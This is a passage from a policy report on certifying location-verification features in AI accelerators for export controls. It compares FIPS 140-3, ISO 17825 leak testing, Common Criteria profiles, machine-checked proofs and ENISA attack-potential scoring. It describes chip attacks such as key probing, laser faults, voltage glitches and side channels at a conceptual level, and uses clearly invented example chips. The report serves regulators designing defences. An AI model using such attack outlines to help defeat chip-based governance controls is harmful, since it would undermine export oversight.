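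Both AMD certificates also carry the caveat that there is no assurance about the security of keys loaded from outside the module. Some manufacturers create device keys on a factory computer and then write them into the chips. A certificate with this caveat would be no evidence of how well the factory protected those keys, and the Android leaks show that factories and suppliers do fail to keep such keys secret.

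Nvidia's accelerators have the fused key and secure boot that a location check needs, as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe. The design is also meant to protect a customer's data from whoever operates the server, so the attacker they have in mind resembles a smuggler. Their paper does not cover certification. To use certificate 5446 as evidence for location verification, a regulator would have to check in the H100's security policy that the boundary includes the fused key, the boot process and the code that signs the reply.

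Even a perfect match would not cover the governance feature itself, because FIPS 140-3 contains no test of location or metering. Suppose a chip's metering firmware is outside the boundary of a level 4 module, counts only a tenth of the chip's operations, and passes that total to the module to be signed. The signature would be valid and the module would have behaved exactly as the standard requires, but the regulator would have a signed record of a false total. NIST (2025) notes that its certification mark "does not imply product endorsement".

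### The trouble with a fixed test for leaks

Both AMD certificates mark non-invasive security as not applicable. In a non-invasive attack, the attacker leaves the chip intact and measures something that varies slightly with the secret data, such as the chip's power consumption or the radio waves it gives off, then works out the key from many measurements. Engineers call these leaks side channels. They matter a great deal for governance features because a chip's owner can keep measuring it for months.

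FIPS 140-3 leaves the validation programme to define the tests for this area, and the programme had not done so when it validated Genoa and Turin, so the mark does not reflect badly on AMD. The obvious candidate for those tests is ISO/IEC 17825, an international standard meant to turn side-channel testing into a conformance test with a fixed procedure and a pass mark.

The main procedure works like this. The tester records the chip's power consumption while it processes the same input again and again, and then while it processes random inputs. Each recording is a trace, which may contain many thousands of points in time. At each point the tester compares the two groups by computing

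*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

where *m* is a group's average, *s* its standard deviation and *n* the number of traces in it. A chip that leaks nothing should show no real difference between the groups, so *t* should stay near zero. By convention, a value above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as a leak.

ISO 17825 tests whether a chip's side-channel traces depend on the data it processes. If they don't, no attack that relies on such a dependence should work, so the tester doesn't have to try every known attack. Whitnall and Oswald (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, found serious statistical faults in the standard's first edition, from 2016. For example, it fixed the number of traces at 10,000 for level 3 and 100,000 for level 4, regardless of how noisy the chip was or how small the leak. With fixed trace counts and thresholds, the test can pass a leaky device or fail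 a sound one.

A leaky chip can pass if the test uses too few traces. Suppose a leak shifts the average at one point by a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation. With 10,000 traces split equally between the two groups, the expected value of *t* is 2.5 and the chance that *t* exceeds 4.5 is about 2%, so the chip almost always passes. With 100,000 traces, the expected value is 7.9 and the same chip almost always fails.

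An owner can exceed either number. If the chip signs ten replies a second, its owner can collect a million traces in about 28 hours, and the expected value of *t* rises to 25. Detecting a leak is easier than recovering a key from it, and some leaks are useless to an attacker. But a pass at 10,000 traces is still weak evidence that the chip would resist someone who can collect a hundred times as many.

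A chip with no leak can fail because the test checks so many points. At any given point on such a chip, *t* goes above 4.5 or below −4.5 about seven times in a million. In a trace with 100,000 independent points, the chip therefore has a 49% chance of failing. Neighbouring points in a real trace tend to move together, so the true figure would be lower. The tester can require the same point to fail in a second set of traces, which makes false alarms rare but real leaks easier to miss.

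The test also makes it hard for a regulator to compare vendors, because it measures a leak relative to noise that comes from both the chip and the laboratory's equipment. The same chip will look better when measured with a poor probe than with a good one. If vendor A's laboratory is more skilled than vendor B's, A's chip may fail and B's may pass even though B's leaks more. Because both tests use the same fixed number of traces, the two results wrongly appear comparable.

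The figures of 10,000 and 100,000 belong to the edition of the standard that Whitnall and Oswald criticised. ISO published a second edition in 2024, but the underlying difficulty does not depend on the edition. A laboratory could address it by reporting the smallest leak that its test would probably have detected, given the noise it measured. Two vendors' results would then be comparable if both laboratories could have detected a leak of the same absolute size.

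### What a regulator could borrow

Conformance testing suits some parts of a governance feature well. A test suite for location verification could send each chip 10,000 requests and check that every reply has a valid signature and contains the fresh random number. It could load firmware with a single altered bit and check that the chip refuses to start, then do the same with an old version that the vendor has withdrawn. It could also compare the public keys of several hundred chips to check that no two are the same.

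Once someone has written the test suite, most of this testing needs no special equipment, and the same suite would work on every vendor's accelerators with small changes. Two laboratories should get the same results from the same chip, which the regulator could check by sending it to both. The suite would also catch mistakes that vendors make in practice. Android phones that shipped with broken attestation would have failed such a test immediately, provided that someone ran it on phones bought from a shop rather than samples picked by the manufacturer.

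FIPS 140-3 would be a reasonable foundation for such a suite. It already covers signatures, random numbers and key handling, and vendors and laboratories know how to work with it. The regulator would need to set the same boundary for every vendor, from secure boot to the signed reply, and a minimum level for each area instead of one overall level. For physical security the minimum should probably be level 3, since an owner can ignore tamper evidence. Vendors would object that no accelerator is known to meet this today, and the objection has some merit if the law requires the Commerce Department to use techniques that are already feasible.

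These tests would not show whether a chip can resist an inventive attacker. A tester changes one bit of the firmware and confirms that the chip does not start. An attacker might instead leave the firmware's signature alone and look for a flaw in the code that reads it, or disturb the chip's power supply during the check. The regulator can add published attacks to the suite and run them against every vendor's chips, but to find unpublished ones it needs testers who are free to try attacks outside the suite.

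## Expert evaluation against a shared Common Criteria profile

Under the Common Criteria, a laboratory checks the product against written requirements, as it does for FIPS 140, but its evaluators also study the design, search for weaknesses themselves and try to exploit them. Vendors have used the standard for products as different as smartcards and network switches.

### What the laboratory evaluates

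The vendor first writes a security target, a document that defines the target of evaluation and the claims the laboratory will check. It lists the assets that need protection, the threats to them and the assumptions about the product's surroundings. It then sets functional requirements, which describe what the product must do. One from the standard's catalogue is that the product must identify each user before doing anything else on that user's behalf. The document also sets assurance requirements, which describe what the vendor must hand over and how deeply the laboratory must examine it.

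Common Criteria groups assurance requirements into seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7. Each includes a minimum AVA_VAN level, which sets how strong an attacker the evaluators must assume.

| Level | Main evidence that the level adds | Minimum AVA_VAN | Assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | A basic description of the product's interfaces | 1 | Basic |
| EAL2 | An outline of the design | 2 | Basic |
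| EAL3 | More design detail, and controls on the development site | 2 | Basic |
| EAL4 | Detailed design and source code | 3 | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | A more rigorous, partly formal design description | 4 | Moderate |
| EAL6 | A formal model of the security policy | 5 | High |
| EAL7 | A formal specification and high-level design | 5 | High |

Each higher level mostly adds documentation and scrutiny. The AVA_VAN column is the closest the table comes to measuring resistance to attack, and a vendor can raise the AVA_VAN level separately. A product at EAL4 that meets one or more stronger requirements is called "EAL4 augmented", or EAL4+. The plus sign might mean AVA_VAN.5, which is resistance to an attacker with high attack potential, or only a procedure for handling reported flaws. Slegers (2017), in *CC for Smart Cards and Mobile Security*, reported that smartcards accounted for over 90%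 of the certificates that listed AVA_VAN.5, and did not count flaw-handling among the augmentations that have an impact. A regulator should therefore ask for the AVA_VAN level rather than rely on the plus sign.

### Nvidia's certificate for DRIVE OS

In February 2026 Nvidia obtained a Common Criteria certificate for the hypervisor in DRIVE OS, its operating system for cars. A hypervisor lets several operating systems share one chip and keeps them out of each other's memory. Brown (2026), in *Certification Report NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*, gives the level as EAL4 augmented with flaw handling. According to sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*, the AVA_VAN level is 3 and the certificate runs until February 2031.

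Nvidia's evaluation is good evidence that an accelerator vendor can get through a Common Criteria evaluation. Its security target went through 14 versions between August 2024 and December 2025, several of them to address comments (NVIDIA, 2025). Nvidia also had to open its development sites to auditors. The laboratory, SGS Brightsight in the Netherlands, repeated all of Nvidia's own tests, added a few, and found no exploitable vulnerability in three weeks of penetration testing.

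The certificate provides almost no evidence about location verification, even on the automotive chip that runs the software. The target of evaluation consists of four software components and excludes both the chip and the firmware that performs secure boot. The security target assumes that the hardware is "physically secure and resistant to tampering" and that the boot firmware is trustworthy. For a location check, this would mean assuming that nobody can extract the device key or break secure boot, but whether someone can do so is most of what the regulator wants to find out. Brown records that the evaluators spent all three weeks on logical tests, so nobody probed a chip or disturbed its power supply.

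These choices were reasonable for Nvidia's purpose, since a hypervisor cannot defend the silicon under it and car makers mainly want to know that a flaw in the entertainment system won't spread to the brakes. But a regulator has to read the security target to discover them, because the certification report is a poor substitute. Brown's report states that the product's own functions counter every threat the evaluation revealed. An instruction immediately after that sentence, apparently left over from a template, is to keep it only if no assumptions about the environment counter threats. The security target has four assumptions, including the one about tampering. This is probably a clerical error and doesn't suggest that the testing was careless, but anyone who relied on the sentence would overestimate what the product does by itself.

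### How a vendor can narrow the claim

Nvidia's security target for DRIVE OS does not follow any protection profile, so Nvidia chose the boundary, threats and assurance level itself. Other vendors in the same Dutch scheme chose differently. According to sec-certs, MediaTek's hypervisor platform was certified at EAL3 augmented and Samsung's TrustWare 3.0 at EAL2 augmented. Brightsight evaluated both TrustWare and DRIVE OS. The difference between Samsung's EAL2 and Nvidia's EAL4 therefore reflects what each vendor asked for and may have little to do with which product is harder to attack.

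A vendor can also change its security claim during the evaluation. Suppose a laboratory finds that someone with physical access to an accelerator can read its device key. The vendor could redesign the chip, which might take years, or add an assumption to the security target that the data centre keeps unauthorised people away from the hardware. Either way, the product can pass. The evaluators check that the security target is coherent and that its requirements address the threats it lists, but they do not check whether its assumptions hold for smuggled chips.

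A protection profile takes most of these choices away from the vendor, provided that it demands close conformance. There are three types:

- Under *demonstrable* conformance, a vendor may solve the same security problem in a different way if it can argue that its solution is at least as good.
- Under *strict* conformance, the security target must contain every threat and requirement in the profile. The vendor may add requirements, but may not add an assumption that disposes of a threat the product is supposed to counter.
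- Under *exact* conformance, the vendor may add nothing either, and chooses only among options that the profile itself lists.

Exact conformance makes certificates easiest to compare. Strict conformance seems better for governance features, because it still sets a minimum for every vendor and lets a vendor claim more for a more resistant chip. Demonstrable conformance would reopen much of the argument the profile was meant to settle.

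Even strict conformance leaves a gap that matters more for governance features than for most products. Brown notes that some of DRIVE OS's countermeasures depend on the user following the guidance accurately. That is a normal condition for a product that protects its user, but the user of a location check may be the attacker, who will read the guidance to learn which instructions to violate. A profile for governance features would have to require that they resist attack just as well when the owner ignores every instruction.

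### A sketch of a profile for location verification

A usable profile could follow the layout of Nvidia's security target. The outline below is specific enough to show where the difficulties are.

The target of evaluation would be the part of the accelerator, including its silicon, that holds the device key, checks the firmware at start-up and signs the reply. The target would exclude the host server, the landmarks and the cores that run the customer's programs. The assets to protect would be the device key, the boot code and firmware, the record of firmware versions the vendor has withdrawn, and the signed reply.

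The attacker would be the chip's owner, with unlimited time alone with it and other chips to spare. The owner might try to extract the key, run altered or outdated firmware, get in through the factory's test interfaces, or move the component that holds the key to another machine and keep using the rest. For example, if the key sits in a separate small chip on the circuit board, that chip could stay in Malaysia and answer the landmark server's location checks while the accelerator worked in Shenzhen.

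The profile would assume that the landmarks are where the verifier thinks they are, that nobody has tampered with them, and that the vendor's list of genuine chips is correct. It would not assume that the data centre is secure or the host honest. Nor should it assume that the factory that installs the keys is secure, because the assurance requirements can cover the factory through site audits. Those audits would address the gap that AMD's FIPS certificates leave for keys loaded from outside the module.

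| Functional requirement | What the chip must do |
|---|---|
| Confined key | Hold a key that no other chip has, on the same silicon as the arithmetic units, and never output it |
| Fresh reply | Sign the landmark's random number together with the chip's identity and firmware version |
| Verified boot | Refuse firmware that the vendor has not signed or has withdrawn |
| Closed test access | Give no route to the key or firmware through factory interfaces |
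| Physical resistance | Protect the key and the boot check against probing, induced faults and side-channel measurement |
| Prompt reply | Answer within a fixed time, even under full load |

The standard's catalogue has components that suit most of these, but none that quite fits the prompt reply. Whoever writes the profile would have to define that requirement, which the standard allows. Without it, chips from different vendors could be located with very different precision. Each millisecond a chip takes to sign its reply adds 150 kilometres to the radius within which it might be, unless the verifier can safely subtract the signing time.

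The level should be AVA_VAN.5, at least for the key and the boot check. AVA_VAN.3, the level of DRIVE OS, assumes an attacker with enhanced-basic potential, which underestimates an organisation that owns 10,000 chips and may have a state laboratory's help. The higher level takes more work. ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), draft guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, suggests about three person-months of testing for a new smartcard chip at AVA_VAN.5, assuming that the evaluators have already finished the vulnerability analysis. That is roughly four times what Brightsight spent on DRIVE OS, and an accelerator is far more complex than a smartcard chip.

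Keeping the boundary small would help. So would certifying in layers, which Slegers describes for smartcards. The chip, its cryptographic library, the operating system and the applications are certified separately, and each evaluation reuses the results from the layer below. Different laboratories can evaluate different layers. An accelerator vendor might certify a small security block once, at AVA_VAN.5, and evaluate the firmware on top of it separately. The drawback is that each project then depends on the others, and a flaw in the block would undermine every certificate above it.

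### The clauses vendors would fight over

A vendor that cannot narrow its own security target has a strong incentive to try to narrow the profile, since one sentence in it could determine whether the company has to redesign a chip. Vendors would usually take part in drafting the profile because they employ the engineers who know the products.

Physical attack would probably be the most disputed part of the profile. Vendors and cloud companies could argue that large data centres have guards, cameras and locked cages, so an attacker would struggle to remove a chip unnoticed. That is a fair description of a well-run site with an honest operator, but these protections don't help if the operator is cheating or the chip never reached the site. If the profile assumed physical security, chips in a smuggler's warehouse would still have a valid certificate, but the conditions it depends on would not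 be met.

The host server raises a similar problem. A vendor would save money by letting driver software on the host do part of the work, such as checking the firmware version or choosing which requests to pass on for signing. The profile could permit this by assuming that the host runs approved software, but the chip's owner controls the host and could change that software. A clause allowing this would be easy to miss because it might read as a harmless note about "required non-TOE software".

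Requiring the key to be on the same silicon as the arithmetic units would divide the vendors. A company that already builds its chips this way would want the requirement, partly because it would burden competitors that keep the key in a separate chip. Those competitors might reply that a dedicated security chip protects the key better, and they could be right. A regulator could settle the matter by requiring only that the accelerator be unusable once separated from the key, and letting each vendor show how its design achieves this.

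Lobbying over which requirements should be optional would be less visible. If the profile makes physical resistance optional, two chips can both conform when only one has it, and the regulator would again have to compare their security targets line by line. The regulator would need engineers who could follow discussions about which requirements to make optional. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the Chip Security Act includes ten extra staff, but they have other duties.

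Objections about timing would have more merit. No data-centre accelerator is known to have passed at AVA_VAN.5, and requiring that level immediately might leave no chips to export. The regulator could accept AVA_VAN.3 for existing chips and require AVA_VAN.5 for designs released after a fixed date, as long as it did not treat the two grades as equivalent. Europe already has profiles for electricity meters and tachographs, devices whose owners sometimes want to cheat, so the regulator would have precedents to work from.

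### Which governments would accept the certificate

A vendor would like to be evaluated once and use the certificate everywhere. The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which the United States and many other countries have signed, is meant to make that possible, but Brown explains that it covers certificates for vendor-written security targets only up to EAL2, plus flaw handling. DRIVE OS has EAL4, so the other signatories are committed to recognising only the EAL2 part of its certificate. Certificates against a collaborative profile, which an international group of experts writes under the arrangement, can go up to EAL4 and therefore AVA_VAN.3. The arrangement does not oblige any government to accept AVA_VAN.5.

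The American scheme, run by the National Security Agency, accepts only products that claim exact conformance to an approved profile, so Nvidia could not have certified DRIVE OS under it using its own security target. The scheme's profiles also mostly assume weak attackers. The Commerce Department could still accept a European certificate at AVA_VAN.5, because the ceiling limits only what governments must recognise. The department would be relying on its own judgement of the foreign laboratory and certification body.

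European countries have gone further among themselves. Under an older agreement, SOG-IS, they recognise each other's certificates up to EAL4 for any product, and above that in a few technical domains, the best known being smartcards and similar devices. The expertise for judging physical attacks is concentrated in those domains. The EU has since adopted a common scheme, the EUCC, which has applied since February 2025 and whose certificates are valid in every member state. It normally allows AVA_VAN.4 and 5 only for products in an established technical domain or under a listed profile. An accelerator meets neither condition, so its sponsors would have to persuade the European authorities that a security block inside a large chip is a "similar device", or get the new profile onto the list.

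China is outside the worldwide arrangement for recognising Common Criteria certificates. It has a national version of the standard and its own evaluators, and no signatory has to recognise their certificates. This makes little difference to American export controls, because the Chinese government has no part in approving the chips, but it would matter a great deal for an international agreement that also covered Chinese accelerators. A Chinese company can apply to a European scheme, as Huawei has done for other products, but the American and Chinese governments would then both have to trust a laboratory in a third country with the chip's design.

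### Machine-checked proof as further evidence

Formal verification can now provide evidence about software without relying on attempted attacks. Someone states a property of a program mathematically, and a small, trusted program called a proof checker confirms each step of a proof that the property holds. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof. EAL6 and EAL7 already call for formal descriptions, but mainly of the design, and writing proofs about the actual code used to take experts years.

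AI has greatly reduced the work needed for formal software verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from existing tests that feed a library unusual inputs and check for crashes. For 239 of these test programs, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) adds that the work took a few weeks and that the results hold within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. The proofs do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

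*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond ruling out crashes to prove properties much closer to those of a location check. AI agents at Google DeepMind proved properties of the code of the messaging protocol Signal, including authentication, which means roughly that nobody can impersonate one party to the other. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but nobody has to read them because the checker verifies them. People do have to trust some 26,000 lines that define the processor and the properties.

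That division of labour suits a regulator, which could write the properties once, as an annex to the profile, and ask each vendor to prove them about its own firmware. One property might be that no message from the host can make the firmware sign a reply without the landmark's random number. If two vendors both proved this, their evidence on that point would be equivalent in a stronger sense than if their laboratories had each found no successful attack in three weeks. Even after a long run of failed attacks, another might succeed, as the 3/*n* rule shows, whereas a proof covers every input the statement allows.

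The statement and the model then become the weak points. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. If the specification omits the withdrawn firmware versions, a vendor can prove that its chip meets the specification even though the chip accepts those versions. Vendors would also need models of different processors. For example, AMD's secure processor uses an Arm core, so Anthropic's RISC-V model would not work for it. A mistake in one vendor's model would affect only that vendor's proof.

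A proof about firmware also cannot establish how the chip behaves under physical attack. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, lists the assumptions behind one such proof, including that the processor matches a specific model and that nothing outside the running program interferes with it. An owner who disturbs the power supply so that the chip skips an instruction violates the second assumption. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to that chip. Such a model also omits power consumption and radio emissions, so the proof cannot rule out side channels that use them. The proof also does not cover an attacker who reads the key directly from the silicon, or a chip that runs other firmware because its secure boot has failed.

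Proof is still useful because it can rule out some of the logical flaws that a smuggler could exploit on every chip with little effort. If vendors proved the firmware properties before the evaluation began, the laboratory could spend most of its three months of AVA_VAN.5 analysis on the hardware.

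## Scoring attack effort with the smartcard method

By the end of its hardware analysis, a laboratory has often found attacks that work or would work with more time. It then has to decide whether the easiest one is hard enough for the chip to pass. Smartcard evaluators decide this by giving each attack points for the effort it takes. If two vendors' chips both score 31 points, a regulator might hope they are equally hard to attack.

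The points come from ENISA's guidance for smartcards and similar devices. Version 2 of the guidance was a draft in February 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) added it to the rules of the EUCC, the EU's certification scheme, from 29 December 2025, and ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme* page lists it as the applicable version. Evaluations already under way could finish with the previous version, which differs only slightly.

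### How the points work

ENISA divides an attack into two phases. In the identification phase, the attacker works out the attack, shows that it succeeds on one chip and writes step-by-step instructions. In the exploitation phase, a different attacker follows those instructions to repeat the attack on another chip of the same type. Identification roughly corresponds to the fixed cost *F* in the smuggler's calculation, and exploitation to the cost *a* of attacking each chip.

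The evaluators give points for both phases and add them up:

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
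| Knowledge of the design | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted (shared under a non-disclosure agreement) | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ (known to a few individuals) | 9 | Not practical |
| Samples of the chip | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
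| | Specialized | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Several bespoke types | 7 | 8 |
| Open samples | Not needed, or public | 0 | – |
| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |

A proficient attacker can follow existing procedures and adjust settings as a manual describes. An expert can also devise new attacks, or adapt a newly published one to a particular chip. The knowledge levels depend on how closely the vendor guards the information the attacker needs. Equipment is rated mainly by purchase price. It is standard up to €10,000, specialized up to €200,000, and bespoke above that.

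Open samples are chips on which the vendor lets the laboratory run its own test software or switch off protections. They make weak spots much quicker to find, but a real attacker might not be able to get one. The laboratory therefore calculates one total for the attack it performed, including points for how hard an open sample is to obtain, and estimates another for the same attack without an open sample. It normally uses the lower total.

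The final total determines the chip's resistance:

| Total for the easiest attack | Resistance | Highest AVA_VAN level it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 or more | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

A chip can pass at the highest level even though the laboratory knows how to break it. If the easiest attack scores 35, the chip counts as resistant to attackers with high attack potential, because the attack takes more effort than they are expected to make.

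### Three invented chips

Suppose a laboratory finds one successful attack on each of three accelerators, X, Y and Z, and uses no open samples. The first number in each cell is for identification and the second for exploitation.

| Factor | X: cheap bus probe | Y: focused ion beam | Z: laser station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 + 4 | 5 + 6 | 5 + 6 |
| Expertise | 5 + 2 | 5 + 4 | 5 + 4 |
| Knowledge | 0 + 0 | 4 + 0 | 2 + 0 |
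| Samples | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 0 + 0 |
| Equipment | 1 + 2 | 5 + 6 | 3 + 4 |
| Open samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 + 8 = **17** | 19 + 16 = **35** | 15 + 14 = **29** |
| Resistance | Basic | High | Moderate |

Chip X sends its key over a connection on the circuit board, where an attacker can read it with a cheap probe. An expert needs up to a month to work out the attack, and a proficient person can then repeat it on another chip within a week. The attack scores 17 points, so X could pass at AVA_VAN.2 but not at AVA_VAN.3.

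Chip Y keeps its key inside the silicon. The attacker needs sensitive design information and a high-end focused ion beam, a machine that cuts and rewires connections inside a chip. An expert needs over a month to develop the attack and up to another month to repeat it on each further chip. Y passes at AVA_VAN.5.

The evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether chip Z passes. Its attacker needs a laser station to disturb the chip during a calculation. Suppose the station costs €250,000 new and €150,000 refurbished. ENISA accepts either price as the basis for classifying equipment. At the refurbished price the station is specialized, so Z scores 29 points and fails at AVA_VAN.5. At the new price it is bespoke, which adds two points in each phase, so Z scores 33 and passes.

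Evaluators can have a similar disagreement over the number of machines. If an attack needs clearly different specialized test benches for different steps, they should rate the equipment as bespoke. If the benches are too similar, as ENISA thinks those for side-channel and fault attacks normally are, evaluators should add only one point to the specialized rating. Evaluators who all agreed on what the attacker did could therefore give Z 29, 30 or 33 points.

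Such disagreements also arise in published examples. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) uses the smartcard points, without open samples, for a certification scheme covering chips in connected devices. One of its examples is a voltage glitch, a brief disturbance of the power supply, that makes a chip accept old firmware with known flaws. GlobalPlatform rates the voltage generator as specialized equipment, and the attack totals 21 points. ENISA lists an electrical glitching workstation as standard equipment, which would reduce the total to 17. At level 3 of GlobalPlatform's scheme, a chip must resist attacks worth up to 20 points, so a chip vulnerable to this attack would fail under ENISA's classification but could pass under GlobalPlatform's.

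GlobalPlatform also rates probing external memory at 21. That attack gets the same points as the one on X except for equipment, because GlobalPlatform expects fast memory lines to need a specialized probe. If the price of a suitable probe dropped below €10,000, the attack would score 17. Researchers have already attacked real servers with cheap bus probes, so the score for an accelerator could easily fall this way during the life of its certificate.

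### How laboratories try to agree

The table leaves room for judgement, so the JIL Hardware Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), an expert group linked to the European certification schemes, helps to keep the ratings consistent. One of its jobs is to settle when a new kind of attack has become mature. Until then, a laboratory can count the time and expertise spent inventing the attack. Under the February 2024 document that ENISA adapted for the EUCC, each certification body chooses the date when laboratories stop counting this effort, and JHAS then harmonises the decisions. A chip's score can therefore fall because an attack has become routine.

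A talk at the smartcard conference CARDIS (2012) explained that catalogues of attacks are another way to improve consistency. The public version of ENISA's catalogue contains only general outlines, but certification bodies hold the detailed descriptions and can give laboratories example ratings. A regulator outside this system would need access to those examples to judge whether a vendor's score was generous.

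The guideline of about three person-months of testing for a new smartcard chip also helps, because a laboratory that tests for much less time has to explain why. The laboratory doesn't have to complete every attack in that time. If an experiment reveals part of a key, the evaluators may estimate how long it would take to recover the rest. They often estimate the exploitation phase too. This saves money, but some of the points in the final score are then based on estimates.

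The vendor can challenge these estimates before the chip is certified. The vendor, laboratory and certification body discuss the rating, and the certification body decides if they cannot agree. The vendor has an interest in arguing for more points, while a regulator that relies on the certificate has no part in the discussion. The reliability of the rating therefore depends heavily on whether the certification body has engineers who can recognize when the vendor's arguments are unsound.

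Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *JIL Minimum ITSEF Requirements* (2020), laboratories that evaluate smartcards must also demonstrate their capabilities. A laboratory could presumably meet such requirements without ever having opened a data-centre accelerator.

No laboratory or certification body appears to have published a comparison in which several laboratories rated the same chip independently, so outsiders cannot tell how much their scores usually differ. If laboratories' totals for one attack averaged 33 points with a standard deviation of two, about one laboratory in ten would give it 30 or less, and the chip would fail at AVA_VAN.5. A larger spread would make the result depend more on the choice of laboratory.

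Laboratories could also find different attacks, which may be a bigger problem than differences in scoring. A team that misses the easiest attack will give the chip too high a score, however carefully it uses the table. To measure both effects, a regulator could send several laboratories identical accelerators with the same deliberate weakness, without telling them what it is, and compare the attacks they find and the points they assign. This would cost several times as much as one evaluation, but the regulator would have to do it only occasionally.

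If vendors published the score for each factor as well as the total, outsiders could catch arithmetic errors. Yuan (2025), in *Assessing Security Levels & Functional Interoperability*, a presentation for the testing company Applus+, rates a voltage glitch against a firmware check at 28 points, or Moderate. For a second version of the attack, which needs less time and expertise, the slide gives a total of 21, but the points in its rows add up to 24. Both totals are Enhanced-Basic in the table that Yuan used, so the mistake doesn't change the rating, but one more point would have made the correct total Moderate.

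### Where accelerators differ from smartcards

This table was not designed for accelerators. O'Donoghue, who chairs GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts, complains in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (2026) that people use the method for purposes it was never meant for because there are few established alternatives. The group is working on a better way to rate software attacks.

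Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres, whereas a smartcard chip is usually smaller than 25, so an attacker who does not know where to aim a laser usually has over thirty times the area to search. But a longer search adds few points. Identification scores five points if it takes over a month and six if it takes over four months, so two years of work scores the same as five months. ENISA's rough guide is that an attack becomes "not practical" only when it would take three to five years. Once somebody has found the small block that holds the key, the size of the rest of the chip matters much less.

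Advanced packaging could make a bigger difference. An accelerator usually shares its package with stacks of memory, linked by thousands of fine connections, and the attacker may need the whole assembly to work after opening it. ENISA scores the same laser attack at 18 on a bare chip, 21 when the chip sits under another package, and 24 when the attacker has to separate two chips that are glued together and reconnect their high-speed links. The package alone can therefore raise a chip's rating from Basic to Enhanced-Basic.

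Whether an accelerator deserves those six points depends on its construction. Its main chip usually lies face down, and an attacker may be able to reach the back by taking off the heatsink. ENISA rates opening an ordinary package from the back as low effort, which earns no points. Evaluators can give extra points only if the vendor has included the package in the target of evaluation, so two chips in identical packages could get different scores.

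The table also handles expensive chips oddly, because points depend on the number of samples, even though ENISA tells evaluators to consider their cost. Using nine samples adds no points, which makes sense for smartcards that cost a few euros each. But nine accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $270,000, and a machine at that price would count as bespoke and add five points. Zero points understates the effort for a small reseller, but an organisation that already has 10,000 smuggled chips can easily spare nine.

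How a chip stores its key affects which attacks are possible, and therefore the score. If the key never leaves the silicon, as in Y, the cheap probe that defeats X won't work. GlobalPlatform gives 30 points to an attack that opens a chip and probes its internal flash memory. Accelerators such as Nvidia's keep a key in fuses, which would rule out some attacks that rely on rewriting the key but not necessarily those that read it.

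The score also depends on whether anyone knows the chip's key, because some side-channel attacks need practice on a chip with a known key. If every accelerator generates its own key and cannot release it, ENISA treats chips with known keys as impractical to obtain. If a factory creates and loads the keys, an attacker could get a chip with a known key, and the points depend on the factory's controls. The vendor would still have to show that the attacker could not practise on a similar product with weaker protection.

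Y's High rating is good evidence that an ordinary reseller could not carry out the attack, but only weak evidence that a state could not. Of Y's 35 points, 20 are for expertise and equipment that a national laboratory probably already has, and four are for sensitive design information, which an intelligence service might steal. The remaining 11 are for time, because the attack takes over a month to develop and up to a month to repeat on each further chip.

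The High band also has no upper limit. A chip whose easiest attack scores 31 and one whose easiest attack scores 50 can both pass at AVA_VAN.5, and their certificates would not show the difference. A regulator worried about attacks by states could ask for the actual score and a list of the resources it assumes.

The score also depends on the choice of table. The EU has a separate table for products such as payment terminals and tachographs, in ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). It gives an expert only five points across both phases, compared with nine for smartcards, and treats every focused ion beam as specialized. Its High band begins at 35. If the attack on Y needs one fully working chip in each phase, Y scores 32, which is Moderate. If the attack needs three working chips in the identification phase, the score rises to 36, which is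 High. A regulator would have to specify the same table for all vendors, or vendors could choose the one that favored their product.

### One shared key or ten thousand separate keys

The method gives a much lower score when chips share a key. If every Y chip contained the same key, an attacker who extracted it from one chip would include it in the script for attacking the others. ENISA gives no points for exploitation in this case, so Y's score would drop from 35 (High) to 19 (Basic). Similarly, GlobalPlatform's 30-point attack on internal flash memory would score only 16 if the memory held a secret shared by a whole class of devices.

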